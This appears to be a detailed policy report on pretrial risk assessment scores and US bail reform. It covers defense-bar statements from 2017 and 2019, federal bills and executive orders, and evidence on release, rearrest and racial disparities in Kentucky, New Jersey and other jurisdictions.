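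Their other example was the Virginia instrument, which they called "race and gender neutral." In *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (The Champion, June 2018), Brandon Buskey and Andrea Woods, lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), examined the study behind that description. The study reported an AUC of 0.686 for white defendants and 0.645 for people of color, a statistically significant difference. The researchers found the instrument neutral only after weighting the risk factors, adding them up and grouping the totals into levels, and they did not publish how they did this.

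Later research has been more favorable to the instruments. *Pretrial Assessments* (2024), a review by the National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies (NAPSA), concludes that most studies found no bias or disparities. Where researchers did find problems, they recommended adjusting and revalidating the instrument instead of dropping it. NAPSA represents the agencies that use these scores, so it has an interest in a favorable conclusion.

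### Eight conditions

The groups endorsed scores "along with" eight checks and balances:

1. Someone must review the data used to develop the instrument for accuracy and reliability.
2. The jurisdiction must regularly and openly examine release rates, conditions, violations and outcomes by race.
3. Inputs should come only from records, such as past convictions and missed court dates, and not from interviews about work, drug use, housing, family or mental health.
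4. Defense lawyers must have a part in choosing the instrument.
5. Courts should use the score within an adversarial hearing that involves prosecutors and defense counsel.
6. Defense lawyers must have the time, training and resources to learn what the instrument leaves out, and a chance to present it.
7. To detain someone preventively, the government must prove at an additional hearing, by clear and convincing evidence, that no conditions would suffice.
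8. Defendants must have a fast appeal against any detention decision.

Several of these conditions would require substantial changes to court procedure. The groups wanted contested hearings with a prepared defense lawyer instead of hearings that last a few minutes. The seventh and eighth conditions closely follow the safeguards in the federal law that the Supreme Court upheld in *Salerno*.

The groups defended the records-only rule by arguing that once an instrument has enough facts from records, interview answers take longer to collect and don't improve its predictions. Defense lawyers had another reason to dislike interviews. In Baltimore, according to The Champion, clients reported answering questions about drug use without a lawyer present and without knowing that the answers could affect their scores. The PSA follows the records-only rule, but two of the examples that the statement cites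 as successes do not. Colorado's instrument included questions about whether defendants had a phone and whether they owned or rented their homes, and Multnomah's revised version took three points off the score of a child who was in school or had a job.

The statement did not cover what defense lawyers should do if a county adopted the score but ignored the conditions. This was a practical problem because a score costs much less than lawyers, hearings and appeals.

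### Objections within the defense bar

Within weeks, NACDL itself was emphasizing other reforms. In July 2017 it welcomed a bipartisan Senate bill against money bail in a news release, *Nation's Criminal Defense Bar Applauds Introduction of Bipartisan Pretrial Integrity and Safety* (2017). Barry Pollack, then its president, praised the right to counsel and a strong presumption of release, and did not mention scores. The release mentions risk assessment only to note that the bill would have states check the instruments for racial, ethnic, gender and class disparities.

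In November, much of New York's defense bar publicly opposed scores that predict danger. In *Bail Reform in New York* (2017), over 100 community and advocacy groups across the state asked Governor Andrew Cuomo to keep these scores out of his bail plans. The signers included the Legal Aid Society, the Bronx Defenders, Brooklyn Defender Services, many county public defenders, and the state's associations of chief defenders and of criminal defense lawyers.

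They objected first on the basis of state law, which let New York judges setting bail consider only whether a defendant would return to court. Legislators had deliberately left dangerousness out of the statute. Scoring defendants on their risk of rearrest would therefore have given judges a new reason to jail people. In states where judges already weighed danger, such a score might instead restrain them.

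The New York groups also disputed the conclusions their national colleagues had drawn from New Jersey. Prosecutors there had to justify detention at a rigorous hearing within days, defendants saw the evidence early, and those in jail had meaningful rights to a speedy trial. In New York, by contrast, prosecutors could withhold evidence until the day of trial. The groups cited a forthcoming study that found negligible effects on release in Kentucky. They also cited figures from Lucas County, Ohio, in a Human Rights Watch report on California's bail system. After the county adopted an instrument, detention rose and the rate of guilty pleas at first appearance doubled. The Ohio figures, like Multnomah's, are before-and-after comparisons, so they can't isolate the effect of the score.

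The groups called the instruments "black boxes" that run on opaque and often proprietary algorithms, which was a fair description of COMPAS but not of the PSA, whose formula was public. They argued more persuasively that the state had alternatives to both money bail and scores. New York law already offered nine forms of bail, including unsecured bonds, but judges almost always chose the two that are hardest to afford. The groups asked the state to require judges to look into what defendants could pay. They also wanted it to abolish both money bail and pretrial detention for misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies, which a legislature can do without estimating anyone's risk.

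The Neighborhood Defender Service of Harlem also signed. Its executive director, Rick Jones, was president of NACDL by the following spring, when he wrote the column in The Champion about scores and racial disparity. He thought New Jersey's program deserved "continued scrutiny and consideration." But he warned that an instrument built on data from a biased system could present the bias as an objective number, and that the appearance of science would make the bias harder to fight. He called the instruments "at best, merely stop-gap measures," less than a year after his association had called them a necessary part of a fair system.

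Buskey and Woods advised defense lawyers, who had to deal with scores whether or not they approved of them, to press judges to follow a score that favors release and to contest one that doesn't. A lawyer can check the record for errors, such as a dismissed case that still counts, or explain that a client missed court because of illness. Buskey and Woods admitted that the two positions conflict, since a lawyer who relies on a score in one case may have to attack the same instrument in the next. To limit the harm this could do, they suggested that low scores lead to release without a hearing and moderate ones to a hearing about conditions. High scores would only allow the state to ask for detention, which it would then have to justify with specific facts that the instrument had not already counted.

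### What changed in March 2019

In July 2018 a coalition of more than 100 civil rights and community groups raised concerns about replacing money bail with scores, according to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*. Eight months later the five defense organizations rewrote their statement. They removed the words "in support of the use of" from the title and changed most of the important sentences.

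| Subject | May 2017 | March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of support | "strongly endorse and call for" | "support" |
| Where | "in all jurisdictions" | Where local defenders and affected communities give reason to expect less detention and less bias |
| Place in a fair system | "a necessary component" | "a component" |
| Concerns about bias | Should guide use, not deter it | Should guide use |
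| Evidence from particular places | Washington, New Jersey, Colorado, Multnomah, Kentucky, Virginia | None |
| Who helps choose the instrument | Defense counsel | Local defenders and affected communities |
| Hearing | Adversarial, with defense counsel and prosecutors | Adversarial, with due process protections and a right to counsel |
| Use of scores for detention | No separate rule | Only to find the least restrictive conditions, "not to justify detention" |
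| If the state fails to prove the need for detention | No stated rule | Presumption of release |

The groups kept the records-only rule, the review of data, the monitoring by race, the demand for time and training, and the fast appeal. They also criticized money bail more sharply, now saying that it "irrationally" penalizes people of limited means. But they changed "must" to "should" in some of the conditions, even though the 2019 text was meant to be more cautious. For example, defense counsel "must have" time and resources in the 2017 text and "should be afforded" them in the 2019 text.

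The ban on using scores to justify detention is the largest addition, and it brings the number of conditions in the statement to nine. The 2017 statement didn't rule out a prosecutor offering a high score as part of the proof that no release conditions would suffice. Under the 2019 text, the state may still seek detention, but it needs other evidence. Judges can use the score only to help choose release conditions, although, as Buskey and Woods had pointed out in 2018, it can't identify which condition would help a particular person.

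The five groups explain the change in a note on the first page. They had backed scores because of the harm done by money bail and because instruments had "played a critical role" in some jurisdictions. Since then they had heard "many thoughtful concerns" that scores could worsen racial disparities, and some public defenders believed they could win fairer systems without scores. The groups mention no new study in the note and do not retract the 2017 examples. They still agreed that local defenders and affected communities should decide whether and how to use an instrument. New York's defenders could therefore oppose scores, and defenders elsewhere could work with them, under the same national policy.

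The compromise left the defense organizations less hostile to scores than some of their former allies. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group that had long promoted risk assessment, fully reversed its position in 2020. "We were wrong," it wrote in its *Updated Position on Risk Assessments*. It added that success in the places that had reformed "hasn't hinged on an assessment tool" but on a commitment to jailing fewer people.

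At least three of the five organizations still present the 2019 statement as their position. NAPD reposted it on May 30, 2026, as *Statement on Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019), with the passage on local deference as the summary. NLADA has the same text on its *Joint Statement on Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019) page, next to its 2015 guide to risk assessment for defenders. On its *Risk Assessment Instruments* page, NACDL calls the use of scores "the subject of ongoing debate" and links to the 2019 statement, though the page seems to have changed little since then, since it still lists a Colorado study as due in 2020. NACDL is much firmer about money. Its pretrial policies call for severe limits on financial bonds and an end to commercial bail bondsmen.

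## What did the bipartisan federal bill propose?

On July 20, 2017, ten weeks after the five defense organizations endorsed risk scores, Senators Kamala Harris (D-California) and Rand Paul (R-Kentucky) introduced a bill to pay states to replace money bail with the scores. Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Carlos Curbelo (R-Florida) introduced a matching bill in October. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Pretrial Integrity and Safety Act of 2017* (2017) offered grants and contained no mandate, so states that wanted to keep money bail did not have to apply.

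### The money

The House bill allowed up to $10 million a year for replacing money bail. State and tribal court systems could share $6.5 million of that through at most six grants a year. The other $3.5 million was for organizations that would train the courts and evaluate the results. Another $5 million a year could go to a national program to collect data on how courts handle defendants. Each grant would last three years, but the bill set money aside only for fiscal year 2018.

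The sponsors' news release, republished by Vote Smart (2017), gives the same $10 million and $5 million but spreads them over three years, which would make the program a third of the size. Even the larger version was small, since six court systems sharing $6.5 million would get about $1.1 million each. The bill puts the cost of jailing people awaiting trial at $38 million a day, so the whole $15 million for 2018 would have covered less than ten hours.

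The data program might have mattered more than its budget suggests. The bill required grant recipients to report release rates, time in jail, court appearance and new arrests by race, sex, age, disability and "charge-risk profile", the combination of a defendant's charge and risk score. Researchers could then have compared Black and white defendants with the same charge and score.

### What grantees had to pursue

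A court system that took the money had to "seek to incorporate and implement" nine elements. The first was to replace money bail with individual assessments of the risk that a defendant would flee or commit a new crime. The assessments had to include "objective, research-based, and locally validated" instruments that did not result in "unwarranted disparities" between groups protected by discrimination law. The bill does not define "unwarranted", and much of the later dispute about scores was over which disparities are unwarranted.

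Most of the other elements concern court procedure and resemble the conditions that the defense groups had set in May. Courts would presume release in most cases. A judge could order preventive detention only after a hearing with defense counsel, and only on clear and convincing evidence that no combination of release conditions would suffice. Defendants would have a lawyer by their first appearance, a quick appeal against detention, and a speedy trial, with consequences for the state if it missed the deadline. Release conditions would have to be the least restrictive that would work, and courts could not charge defendants for them, for example through a fee for wearing an electronic monitor.

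The bill left out some of what the defense groups wanted. It did not guarantee defense lawyers a part in choosing the instrument, and instruments could still use interview answers about jobs or drug use. Prosecutors could offer a high score as evidence for detention. Unlike the federal law upheld in *Salerno*, the bill did not limit detention to serious charges. A state could therefore have qualified for a grant while making more people eligible for preventive detention.

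The requirement to use an instrument may not have been absolute. Under a short clause near the end of the bill, nothing in the program prohibits "the consideration of alternative pretrial release mechanisms" that replace money bail and further the same principles. A state could have cited this clause to seek a grant for a plan such as automatic release on all minor charges, similar to what New York's defenders proposed that November. But the clause covers only the "consideration" of alternatives, and the instrument remained on the list of elements. The Justice Department, which would have awarded the grants, would have had to decide whether a plan without scores qualified.

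### Could a court meet all the targets?

The bill also required grantees to "seek to achieve" numerical targets, but stated no penalty for missing them. Three of the targets applied to defendants as a group: at least 95 percent would return to court, at most 10 percent would be rearrested before trial, and at least 85 percent would be released before trial. Because of the release target, a court could not meet all three by jailing everyone who looked risky.

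Kentucky, Paul's home state, and Washington, DC, have long used risk instruments, and their experience gives a sense of how hard this would be. *The Hidden Costs of Pretrial Detention Revisited* (2022), a study funded by Arnold Ventures, covers nearly 1.5 million Kentucky jail bookings from 2009 to 2018. The figures for Washington, DC, come from Cook (2021), *Statement of Sakira Cook, Senior Director, Justice Reform Program*, which the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights submitted to a House hearing.

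| Measure | Target | Kentucky | Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released before trial | At least 85% | 74% | 94% |
| Returned to court | At least 95% | 83% | 88–90% |
| Rearrested before trial | At most 10% | 12% | About 10% |

Kentucky missed all three targets. Of every 1,000 people booked there, about 744 were released before trial. Roughly 125 of them missed court and 89 were arrested again. To meet the targets, the state would have had to release 850 people, 106 more than it did, with no more than 42 missing court and no more than 85 arrested again. Some of those 106 were probably low-risk people who were in jail because they couldn't afford bail. But releasing them could hardly have reduced the number of people who missed court by two-thirds, from 125 to 42.

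Washington easily met the release target and roughly met the rearrest target, but it fell short on court appearance. The rearrest target would also be hard to meet in New Jersey, where even people with the lowest rearrest score had a rearrest rate of 9 percent in 2018, close to the limit. A court with similar defendants could release 85 percent of them and keep rearrests under 10 percent only if nearly everyone had the lowest score or the court found a way to reduce new offending.

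The bill does not define "return to court" rate. Kentucky counts anyone who missed a single hearing as a failure, and its rate would be higher if it excused people who came back a week later. Faster trials would help meet the targets for both court appearance and arrests, because in the Kentucky data people who spent longer in the community before their case ended were more likely to miss court or be arrested. But some good reforms would make the numbers look worse. If police cited people accused of minor offenses instead of booking them, as Cook recommends, the defendants still counted would be riskier on average.

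Courts had more control over the remaining targets. Every defendant would have a lawyer at the first appearance. Most detention hearings would take place within three days of arrest, and all within seven. The last target was that assessments should not lead to disproportionately high detention rates for any racial or ethnic group.

### The findings on short jail stays

The bill begins with a list of findings, several of them about the harm done by short stays in jail. According to one, low-risk defendants held for as little as three days are 40 percent more likely to commit a crime before trial than comparable defendants released within 24 hours. According to another, those held for 8 to 14 days are 51 percent more likely to commit another crime within two years.

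These figures come from Lowenkamp, VanNostrand and Holsinger (2013), *The Hidden Costs of Pretrial Detention*, a study of 153,407 Kentucky bookings from July 2009 to June 2010, published by the Arnold Foundation. For the results on pretrial crime, the researchers compared defendants who were released before trial after different lengths of time in jail, adjusting for risk level, offense and other characteristics. Low-risk defendants held for two or three days were 1.39 times as likely to be arrested again before trial as those held for no more than a day.

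The bill's numbers are close to the study's, but the bill says that short detention "makes it more likely" that low-risk people will commit new crimes, whereas Lowenkamp and colleagues describe a correlation. People released after three days may differ from people released the same day in ways the data don't capture, such as having no relative who will help. The study also adjusted for risk only roughly, using three broad levels. Two-thirds of the defendants were in the lowest level, and the level was missing for more than a quarter of the people in the pretrial sample.

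The 2022 re-examination, which had about ten times as many bookings and recorded detention in hours, supports part of the bill's case. People jailed for 24 to 47 hours were 24 percent more likely to be arrested again before trial than those jailed for less than a day. The difference was 29 percent for stays one day longer, 45 percent for stays two days longer, and between 38 and 58 percent for longer stays of up to 19 days. The researchers concluded that the "three day rule" could be "safely abandoned" because the higher rate of arrest appeared after the first day.

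The evidence is weaker for the bill's finding that people held for more than 24 hours are less likely to return to court than similar people released sooner. The 2013 study found this pattern, mainly among low-risk defendants, but the re-examination found no consistent link between time in jail and missed court dates.

The newer work also has weaknesses. *Is Pretrial Detention an Effective Deterrent?* (Holsinger, Lowenkamp and Pratt, 2023), a version of it published in a federal probation journal, adjusts for the charge, time in the community, race and sex, but not for criminal record or risk score. The 2022 report states that the result for rearrest held up after adjusting for each person's likelihood of rearrest, but its published table doesn't include that adjustment. The 2023 article also states at one point that people held for more than 23 hours were less likely to be rearrested, but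 its table shows the reverse, so this looks like a misreading.

Studies with stronger designs have produced mixed results on whether detention increases later offending. It did in Harris County, but the study of randomly assigned judges in Philadelphia and Miami found no net effect. The evidence that detention leads to guilty pleas would have supported the sponsors' case better, but they mention it only briefly.

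### Why the sponsors and their supporters backed it

Harris and Paul gave overlapping reasons for the bill but emphasized different ones. In the joint news release, Paul praised "individualized, risk-based assessments" and said the bill would reduce waste and give states more freedom to design their own reforms. Harris objected that staying in jail depends on a person's wealth, and her statement did not mention assessments. The bill's first finding, which appealed to voters worried about crime, says that nearly half of high-risk defendants go free with little or no supervision because they can afford bail. That argument depends on having a risk assessment tool, or something similar, to identify high-risk defendants.

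The release lists supporters from more than 40 organizations, including the NAACP, the ACLU and the Association of Prosecuting Attorneys. Many of them also supported the bill mainly for its effect on money bail. NACDL's summary described the bill's "assessments" as "guidelines that favor release". The ACLU (2017) called the bill "a strong step" that "isn't perfect" and promised to keep working to eliminate all preventive detention, which the bill would have allowed. The Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, presented the bill as relief for people jailed on minor charges. Its statement (SPLC, 2017) cites 75 Alabama cities that had changed their bail practices after its campaign, and does not mention risk scores.

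Supporters on the right focused on safety and cost. In an April 2018 letter, the R Street Institute argued that jailing poor people does nothing for public safety and may encourage crime. The American Bar Association also urged Congress to limit cash bail, according to the title of an article that Lieu shared, listed in ProPublica's *Statements about S.1593*. The sponsors' release named no supporters from the bail industry, which would have lost business wherever a state used the grants as intended.

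Despite this broad support, the bill never got a vote. No other senator joined Harris and Paul as a sponsor, and the Senate Judiciary Committee took no action on it, according to LegiScan's *Pretrial Integrity and Safety Act of 2017*. The House version went to a subcommittee on October 19, 2017, and advanced no further. Both bills died when that Congress ended.

### Federal policy since 2017

The Leadership Conference, one of the bill's named supporters, had come to oppose risk scores by March 2021, when a House subcommittee held a hearing on pretrial reform. Cook told the subcommittee that states should resist using scores in decisions about detention or release conditions. She still endorsed earlier federal bills that would help states end money bail, and she proposed a more ambitious release target of 95 percent. She also asked Congress to examine the federal courts' own instrument. Policymakers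 had hoped that the instrument might raise release rates when it appeared in 2009, but rates fell while courts were adopting it.

The 2017 bill would have offered states new money to give up money bail. President Trump took the opposite approach on August 25, 2025, with an order that puts existing federal funds at risk for places that have done so. The order, *Taking Steps To End Cashless Bail To Protect Americans* (Federal Register, 2025), gave the attorney general 30 days to list the states and localities that have "substantially eliminated" cash bail for crimes that pose a clear threat to public safety and order. Federal agencies must then identify grants and contracts that they could suspend or end, as far as the law allows. The order does not mention risk scores.

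It is unclear which places the order covers. Illinois is the only state that has ended cash bail entirely. PolitiFact notes that New Jersey, New Mexico and Washington, DC, have limited it, while Harris County must release most misdemeanor defendants without secured bail under a court settlement. The order lists vandalism and burglary among the threatening crimes, and coverage depends on the attorney general's "opinion", so it could also apply to some of these other places.

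The order has had little visible effect on funding. The attorney general must send the list to the president but need not publish it, and no list appears to have been made public. Supporters of bail reform argue that the president lacks the power to withdraw the money. They cite a recent ruling that blocked the administration from revoking funds, according to WGLT (2025), a public radio station in Illinois.

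The administration's case rests on claims about flight and crime. As he signed the order, Trump said of people released without cash bail that "you never see the person again" (Goldin, 2025). Goldin reported for the Associated Press that studies of bail reform and crime have had mixed results. In Washington, which rarely uses money bail, nearly nine in ten released defendants made their court dates. The House Republican Policy Committee's memo *Trump Administration Policies Combatting Cashless Bail* cites a study attributing part of a 36.6 percent rise in New York City crime to the state's 2019 bail law. The rise took place over two years that included the start of the pandemic, so a before-and-after comparison can't show how much the law contributed. The memo also cites a finding that people released under a "zero bail" policy in Yolo County, California, reoffended at a 70 percent higher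 rate than people who posted cash bail, but the two groups may have differed before release.

Washington, D.C., has faced the most direct pressure. A companion order, described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), directs officials to hold people arrested in the city in federal custody, and to seek federal charges and pretrial detention, whenever they can. The House went further in November 2025, passing H.R. 5214 by 237 votes to 179 (POPVOX, *The District of Columbia Cash Bail Reform Act of 2025*). The bill would require judges in the city to detain everyone charged with a violent or "dangerous" crime until trial. For a second group of charges, including rioting, stalking, property destruction and less serious robbery and burglary, judges could release defendants only on secured bail. They could no longer release anyone in either group on a promise to return, however low the person's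 risk.

In the floor debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *District of Columbia Cash Bail Reform Act of 2025* (2025), Glenn Ivey, a Maryland Democrat and former prosecutor, argued that the Supreme Court had upheld preventive detention in *Salerno* because of safeguards such as the detention hearing. Under H.R. 5214, the charge alone would determine whether a defendant was detained, so those safeguards would have no effect. James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who managed the bill, replied that congressional lawyers had found it constitutional and that Democrats had not raised the problem in committee. Ivey's objection is serious, although the Court has not ruled on a law like this.

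Washington's mayor, Muriel Bowser, wrote to Congress that H.R. 5214 would make the city less safe. She credited the city's own 2024 changes to its detention law with helping to reduce violent crime. Those changes expanded the list of charges for which judges must presume that a defendant should stay in jail. Defendants can try to rebut that presumption, which H.R. 5214 would not allow. The changes expire at the end of 2026, and the city council scheduled a first vote for December 1 on making them permanent, which the ACLU of DC opposes in *ACLU-D.C. to the D.C. Council* (2026).

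Congress has shifted its attention from replacing cash bail to defending it. In July 2026 the National Police Association (2026) endorsed a Cashless Bail Reporting Act, arguing that most people with a recent violent felony arrest who are released without bail are arrested again within two years. Most cases end well before two years, so this figure can't be compared with the 2017 bill's 10 percent limit on rearrest before trial. H.R. 5214 reached the Senate on November 20, 2025, and had not advanced further by June 2026, according to Congress Docket's *District of Columbia Cash Bail Reform Act of 2025*. It will lapse unless the Senate passes it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

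## Did release rates rise where scores were adopted?

The defense groups and the sponsors of the 2017 federal bill expected risk scores to help courts release more people safely. The best-known estimate of what scores could achieve comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues simulated bail decisions on New York City cases. They calculated that if a formula had chosen whom to jail, the city could have jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer defendants with no more crime, or had up to 24.7 percent less crime with no more people in jail. In real courts, the gains have been either much smaller or hard to attribute to the scores.

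### The New York simulation

Kleinberg and his colleagues trained a machine-learning model on past cases to predict which released defendants would fail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the model as building many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers then ranked defendants by predicted risk and simulated releasing them, starting with the lowest risk. They got the estimate for crime by stopping at the judges' own release rate, and the estimate for jail by continuing until crime reached the level under the judges' decisions.

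The gains came from changing which defendants were jailed. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 percent, while jailing many whom it rated as safe. "Crime" in the two headline figures means missing court, because that was the only risk New York judges could legally consider. The 24.7 percent is therefore a fall in missed court dates, although the researchers reported that other kinds of crime would fall too.

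The simulation has the same problem as a validation study, which is that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and his colleagues call this the selective labels problem. In machine learning, a "label" is the known outcome from which a model learns, and here judges' release decisions determine which outcomes are known. The simulated rule releases some people whom the judges jailed, so the researchers had to estimate those people's outcomes from released people with similar records. If judges jailed people for good reasons that the records don't show, the simulation makes the formula look better than it is.

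To check for this, the researchers compared lenient judges with strict ones. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100, and the court assigns cases roughly at random, so the two groups are alike. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 released defendants and remove the ten the formula rates riskiest, as if they had been jailed. That leaves 80 people, all with known outcomes, to compare with the strict judge's 80. The formula did better than the strict judges. But this check tests only the formula's choice of additional defendants to jail. Both headline figures also involve releasing people whom judges had jailed, so they still depend partly on filled-in outcomes.

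The simulation also had the formula make every decision, while real courts leave the decision to a judge.

### Kentucky's default

Kentucky was an early test of how judges use risk scores. A 2011 law required judges to consider a score and made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), by Megan Stevenson, then a law professor at George Mason University, examined the results in more than a million criminal cases. It is probably the "forthcoming" Kentucky study that New York's defenders cited in 2017.

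The law at first increased the share of people released without having to post bail, which rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, according to The Intercept (2020). The rise was larger for defendants with low or moderate scores. Even so, judges ignored the default in more than two-thirds of cases.

The share of defendants who got out of jail at all rose much less. One likely reason is that many of the people who no longer had to pay would have found the money and been released anyway. Another is that release became less common for people with high scores, as Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), the PSA's publisher, notes in its summary of the study. Scores give judges a reason to release some defendants and hold others, and the two effects partly cancelled out.

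Within a couple of years, the small gain was gone and the overall release rate was lower than before the law. By the start of 2016, more than half of the initial rise in release without bail had also disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. Ashley Spalding, research director at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, also saw judges overriding the instrument's results.

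In 2013 Kentucky replaced its older instrument with the PSA, and Stevenson found no effect on release. The comparison is useful because the 2011 law stayed in place while the instrument changed. It suggests that a better-designed formula makes little difference if judges treat its results as they treated the old ones. It doesn't show what would have happened in a state with no instrument.

Stevenson also found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for different regional trends. That adjustment matters because Black and white Kentuckians are distributed differently across the state, and local courts vary widely. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* asserts that where Kentuckians live determines whether they stay in jail. The center describes the state's use of release without financial conditions as very low by national standards. In 2018, 89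 percent of released defendants faced no new charge before trial, which suggests that judges could have released more people.

### New Jersey's jails

New Jersey made a much bigger change on January 1, 2017, when it introduced the PSA statewide and largely stopped using money bail. Its jails held 9,235 people awaiting trial at the end of 2015 and 4,997 in June 2019, a drop of 46 percent, according to the New Jersey Judiciary's *Initial Release Decisions for Criminal Justice Reform Eligible Defendants*. Nearly half of that drop came before the reform took effect, as the number had already fallen to 7,271 by the day before. Some of the early decline may reflect officials preparing for the law, which the legislature had passed in 2014.

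Much of the later decline has since reversed. The count reached a low of 4,217 in April 2020, early in the pandemic, then climbed to 7,275 in October 2022, almost exactly where it stood when the reform began. In June 2025 it was 6,661, which is 28 percent below the level at the end of 2015 but only 9 percent below the level on January 1, 2017.

A jail's population depends on how many people enter and how long each one stays, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that judges became stricter. The New Jersey Judiciary attributes it to the suspension of jury trials, which kept detained people waiting longer. The fall before 2020 isn't a direct measure of release decisions either.

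MDRC, a nonprofit research organization, tried to separate the effect of the reform from trends already under way. Arnold Ventures, which had funded the PSA, also paid for the evaluation. The researchers predicted what would have happened in 2017 without the reform and compared this with what did happen, as New Jersey 101.5's *NJ Bail Reform Showing Early Signs of Success, Report Finds* explains. The difference is the estimated effect. This method accounts for the early decline better than a before-and-after comparison if the earlier trends would have continued.

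*Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Anderson, Redcross and colleagues, 2019) reports the first results. Arrests fell by 12.5 percent, mostly for the least serious charges. Police also relied more on summonses, which let people go home with a court date, and less on warrants, which send them to jail to await a first hearing. Law360's *NJ Bail Reform Sees Strides Despite Growing Pains* reports that the number of people who spent ten or more days in jail dropped by a third.

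Accounts of the evaluation differ on whether fewer people entered jail. Law360 reports no initial effect on bookings, while APPR's *A Deeper Look* describes fewer bookings, with the largest decreases in counties that had previously booked the most people.

The changes in policing began before 2017. Police issued summonses in 54 percent of arrests in 2014 and 68 percent in 2018. APPR's *Tremendous Positive Change* credits an official directive and early screening by prosecutors as well as the PSA. The score may have contributed, because officials see a preliminary version when they choose between a summons and a warrant. But it probably could not have prevented arrests for minor offenses, because nobody calculates a score until police have a suspect.

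### Who stays in jail in New Jersey

The clearest change in New Jersey is in money bail. On one day in October 2012, the jails held 1,547 people, 12 percent of all inmates, because they had not paid bail of $2,500 or less. In the same one-day count each year from 2020 to 2024, there were fewer than 100 such people, never more than 1.2 percent of inmates.

Some defendants who would once have been held on high bail are now held through preventive detention. In the first half of 2025, New Jersey charged 42,120 defendants. More than half got a summons and went home. Of the 19,463 charged on a warrant, judges detained 3,880. That was 20 percent of the warrant group and 9 percent of everyone charged, close to the 10 percent that the defense groups had cited in 2017. Only 9 percent of the warrant group were released on recognizance, and most of the rest went home under some level of monitoring.

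These averages hide large differences between counties that use the same instrument and the same decision framework.

| January–June 2025 | Atlantic County | Hudson County |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants charged | 2,366 | 2,374 |
| Charged on a warrant | 823 | 1,105 |
| Prosecutor asked for detention (share of warrant cases) | 80% | 23% |
| Judge agreed (share of requests decided) | 58% | 44% |
| Defendants detained | 374 | 109 |

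Atlantic County detained more than three times as many people as Hudson County, although it charged about the same number and sent fewer of them to jail on warrants. Most of the gap comes from how often prosecutors asked for detention, which they must do in New Jersey before a judge can order it. Atlantic may have more serious cases, which these figures don't measure, but the statewide score has not produced a uniform detention policy.

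The number of people under monitoring rose from 18,741 in 2018 to 45,794 in January 2025, when each member of the pretrial staff had about 115 people to supervise, according to figures the New Jersey Judiciary gave legislators in 2026. Longer cases explain much of the growth, because people stay under supervision until their cases end. The courts asked for another $12.4 million for staff and reported having no money for the drug treatment, housing help or transportation that might keep released people out of trouble.

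### Rearrest, missed court dates and race

There was little sign in the reform's first three years that more releases led to more crime. The share of released defendants charged with a new indictable offense, roughly equivalent to a felony, stayed between 13.7 and 13.8 percent. Between 89 and 91 percent of released defendants came to court. According to ACLU-NJ's summary of the courts' 2018 report, rates of rearrest and missed court dates were "not meaningfully different" from those under money bail. ACLU-NJ's supervising attorney sat on the committee that planned the reform.

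Rearrest then rose sharply. The table gives figures by the year defendants were charged. The courts follow each person until the case ends or October 31 of the next year, whichever comes first.

| Year charged | Charged on a warrant | Case over by the cutoff | New indictable charge while released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 31.6% | 77.1% | 13.8% |
| 2020 | 37.1% | 47.7% | 20.3% |
| 2021 | 42.4% | 49.5% | 20.7% |
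| 2022 | 44.8% | 53.6% | 20.5% |
| 2023 | 37.0% | 46.9% | 17.6% |

The Judiciary attributes the rise in rearrests to slower courts, which gave people more time to be arrested. This is plausible, but it can't be the full explanation, because the rearrest rate fell in 2023 while cases were still slow. The mix of defendants also changed. Police use warrants for more serious cases and riskier people, and the warrant share rose until 2022 and fell in 2023, much as the rearrest rate did.

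Changes in record-keeping also pushed the rate up. New laws led the state to expunge many more low-level cases, which removed them from the data. The people in those cases were generally less likely to be rearrested, so the remaining defendants look riskier than the full group.

Rearrest also rose among people with the same score. Among released people with a rearrest score of 1, the share who faced a new charge of any kind rose from 9 percent in 2018, when the reform was new, to 10.9 percent in 2023. Among those with a score of 6, it rose from 53 to 66.2 percent. People with higher scores were still more likely to be rearrested.

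The most serious new charges remain rare. While on release, about 1.5 percent of defendants charged in 2021 and 2022 faced a new charge under the state's laws on serious violent crimes or guns, as did about 1 percent of those charged in 2023. The court appearance rate rose above 97 percent in 2020, partly because people could attend by phone or video, and has stayed above 90 percent since.

The reform did not change the racial makeup of the jails. Black people made up about 54 percent of inmates in 2012 and again in 2018 and 2019. The total jail population, including sentenced people, fell from 15,006 in 2012 to 7,937 in 2019, so the number of Black inmates on a given day fell from roughly 8,100 to 4,300. The Black share of inmates rose to 60 percent in 2021 and was down to 55.9 percent in October 2024. Black people make up 15.2 percent of the state's residents.

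### Evidence from counties

Several counties adopted the PSA along with other changes, and most studies of them report more releases. MDRC evaluated Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte, in the same project as New Jersey. MDRC's *Pretrial Justice Reform Study* lists among the project's methods a comparative interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and also compares the result with a group that the reform didn't reach.

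Mecklenburg's courts used money bail less and released more people on recognizance, with no increase in missed court dates or new charges. But the largest change came at the first hearing before a magistrate, when staff had not yet completed the PSA, so the magistrates could not have been responding to a defendant's score. The researchers suggest that adopting the PSA set off a change in the local culture. The policies the county introduced with it could also explain the result.

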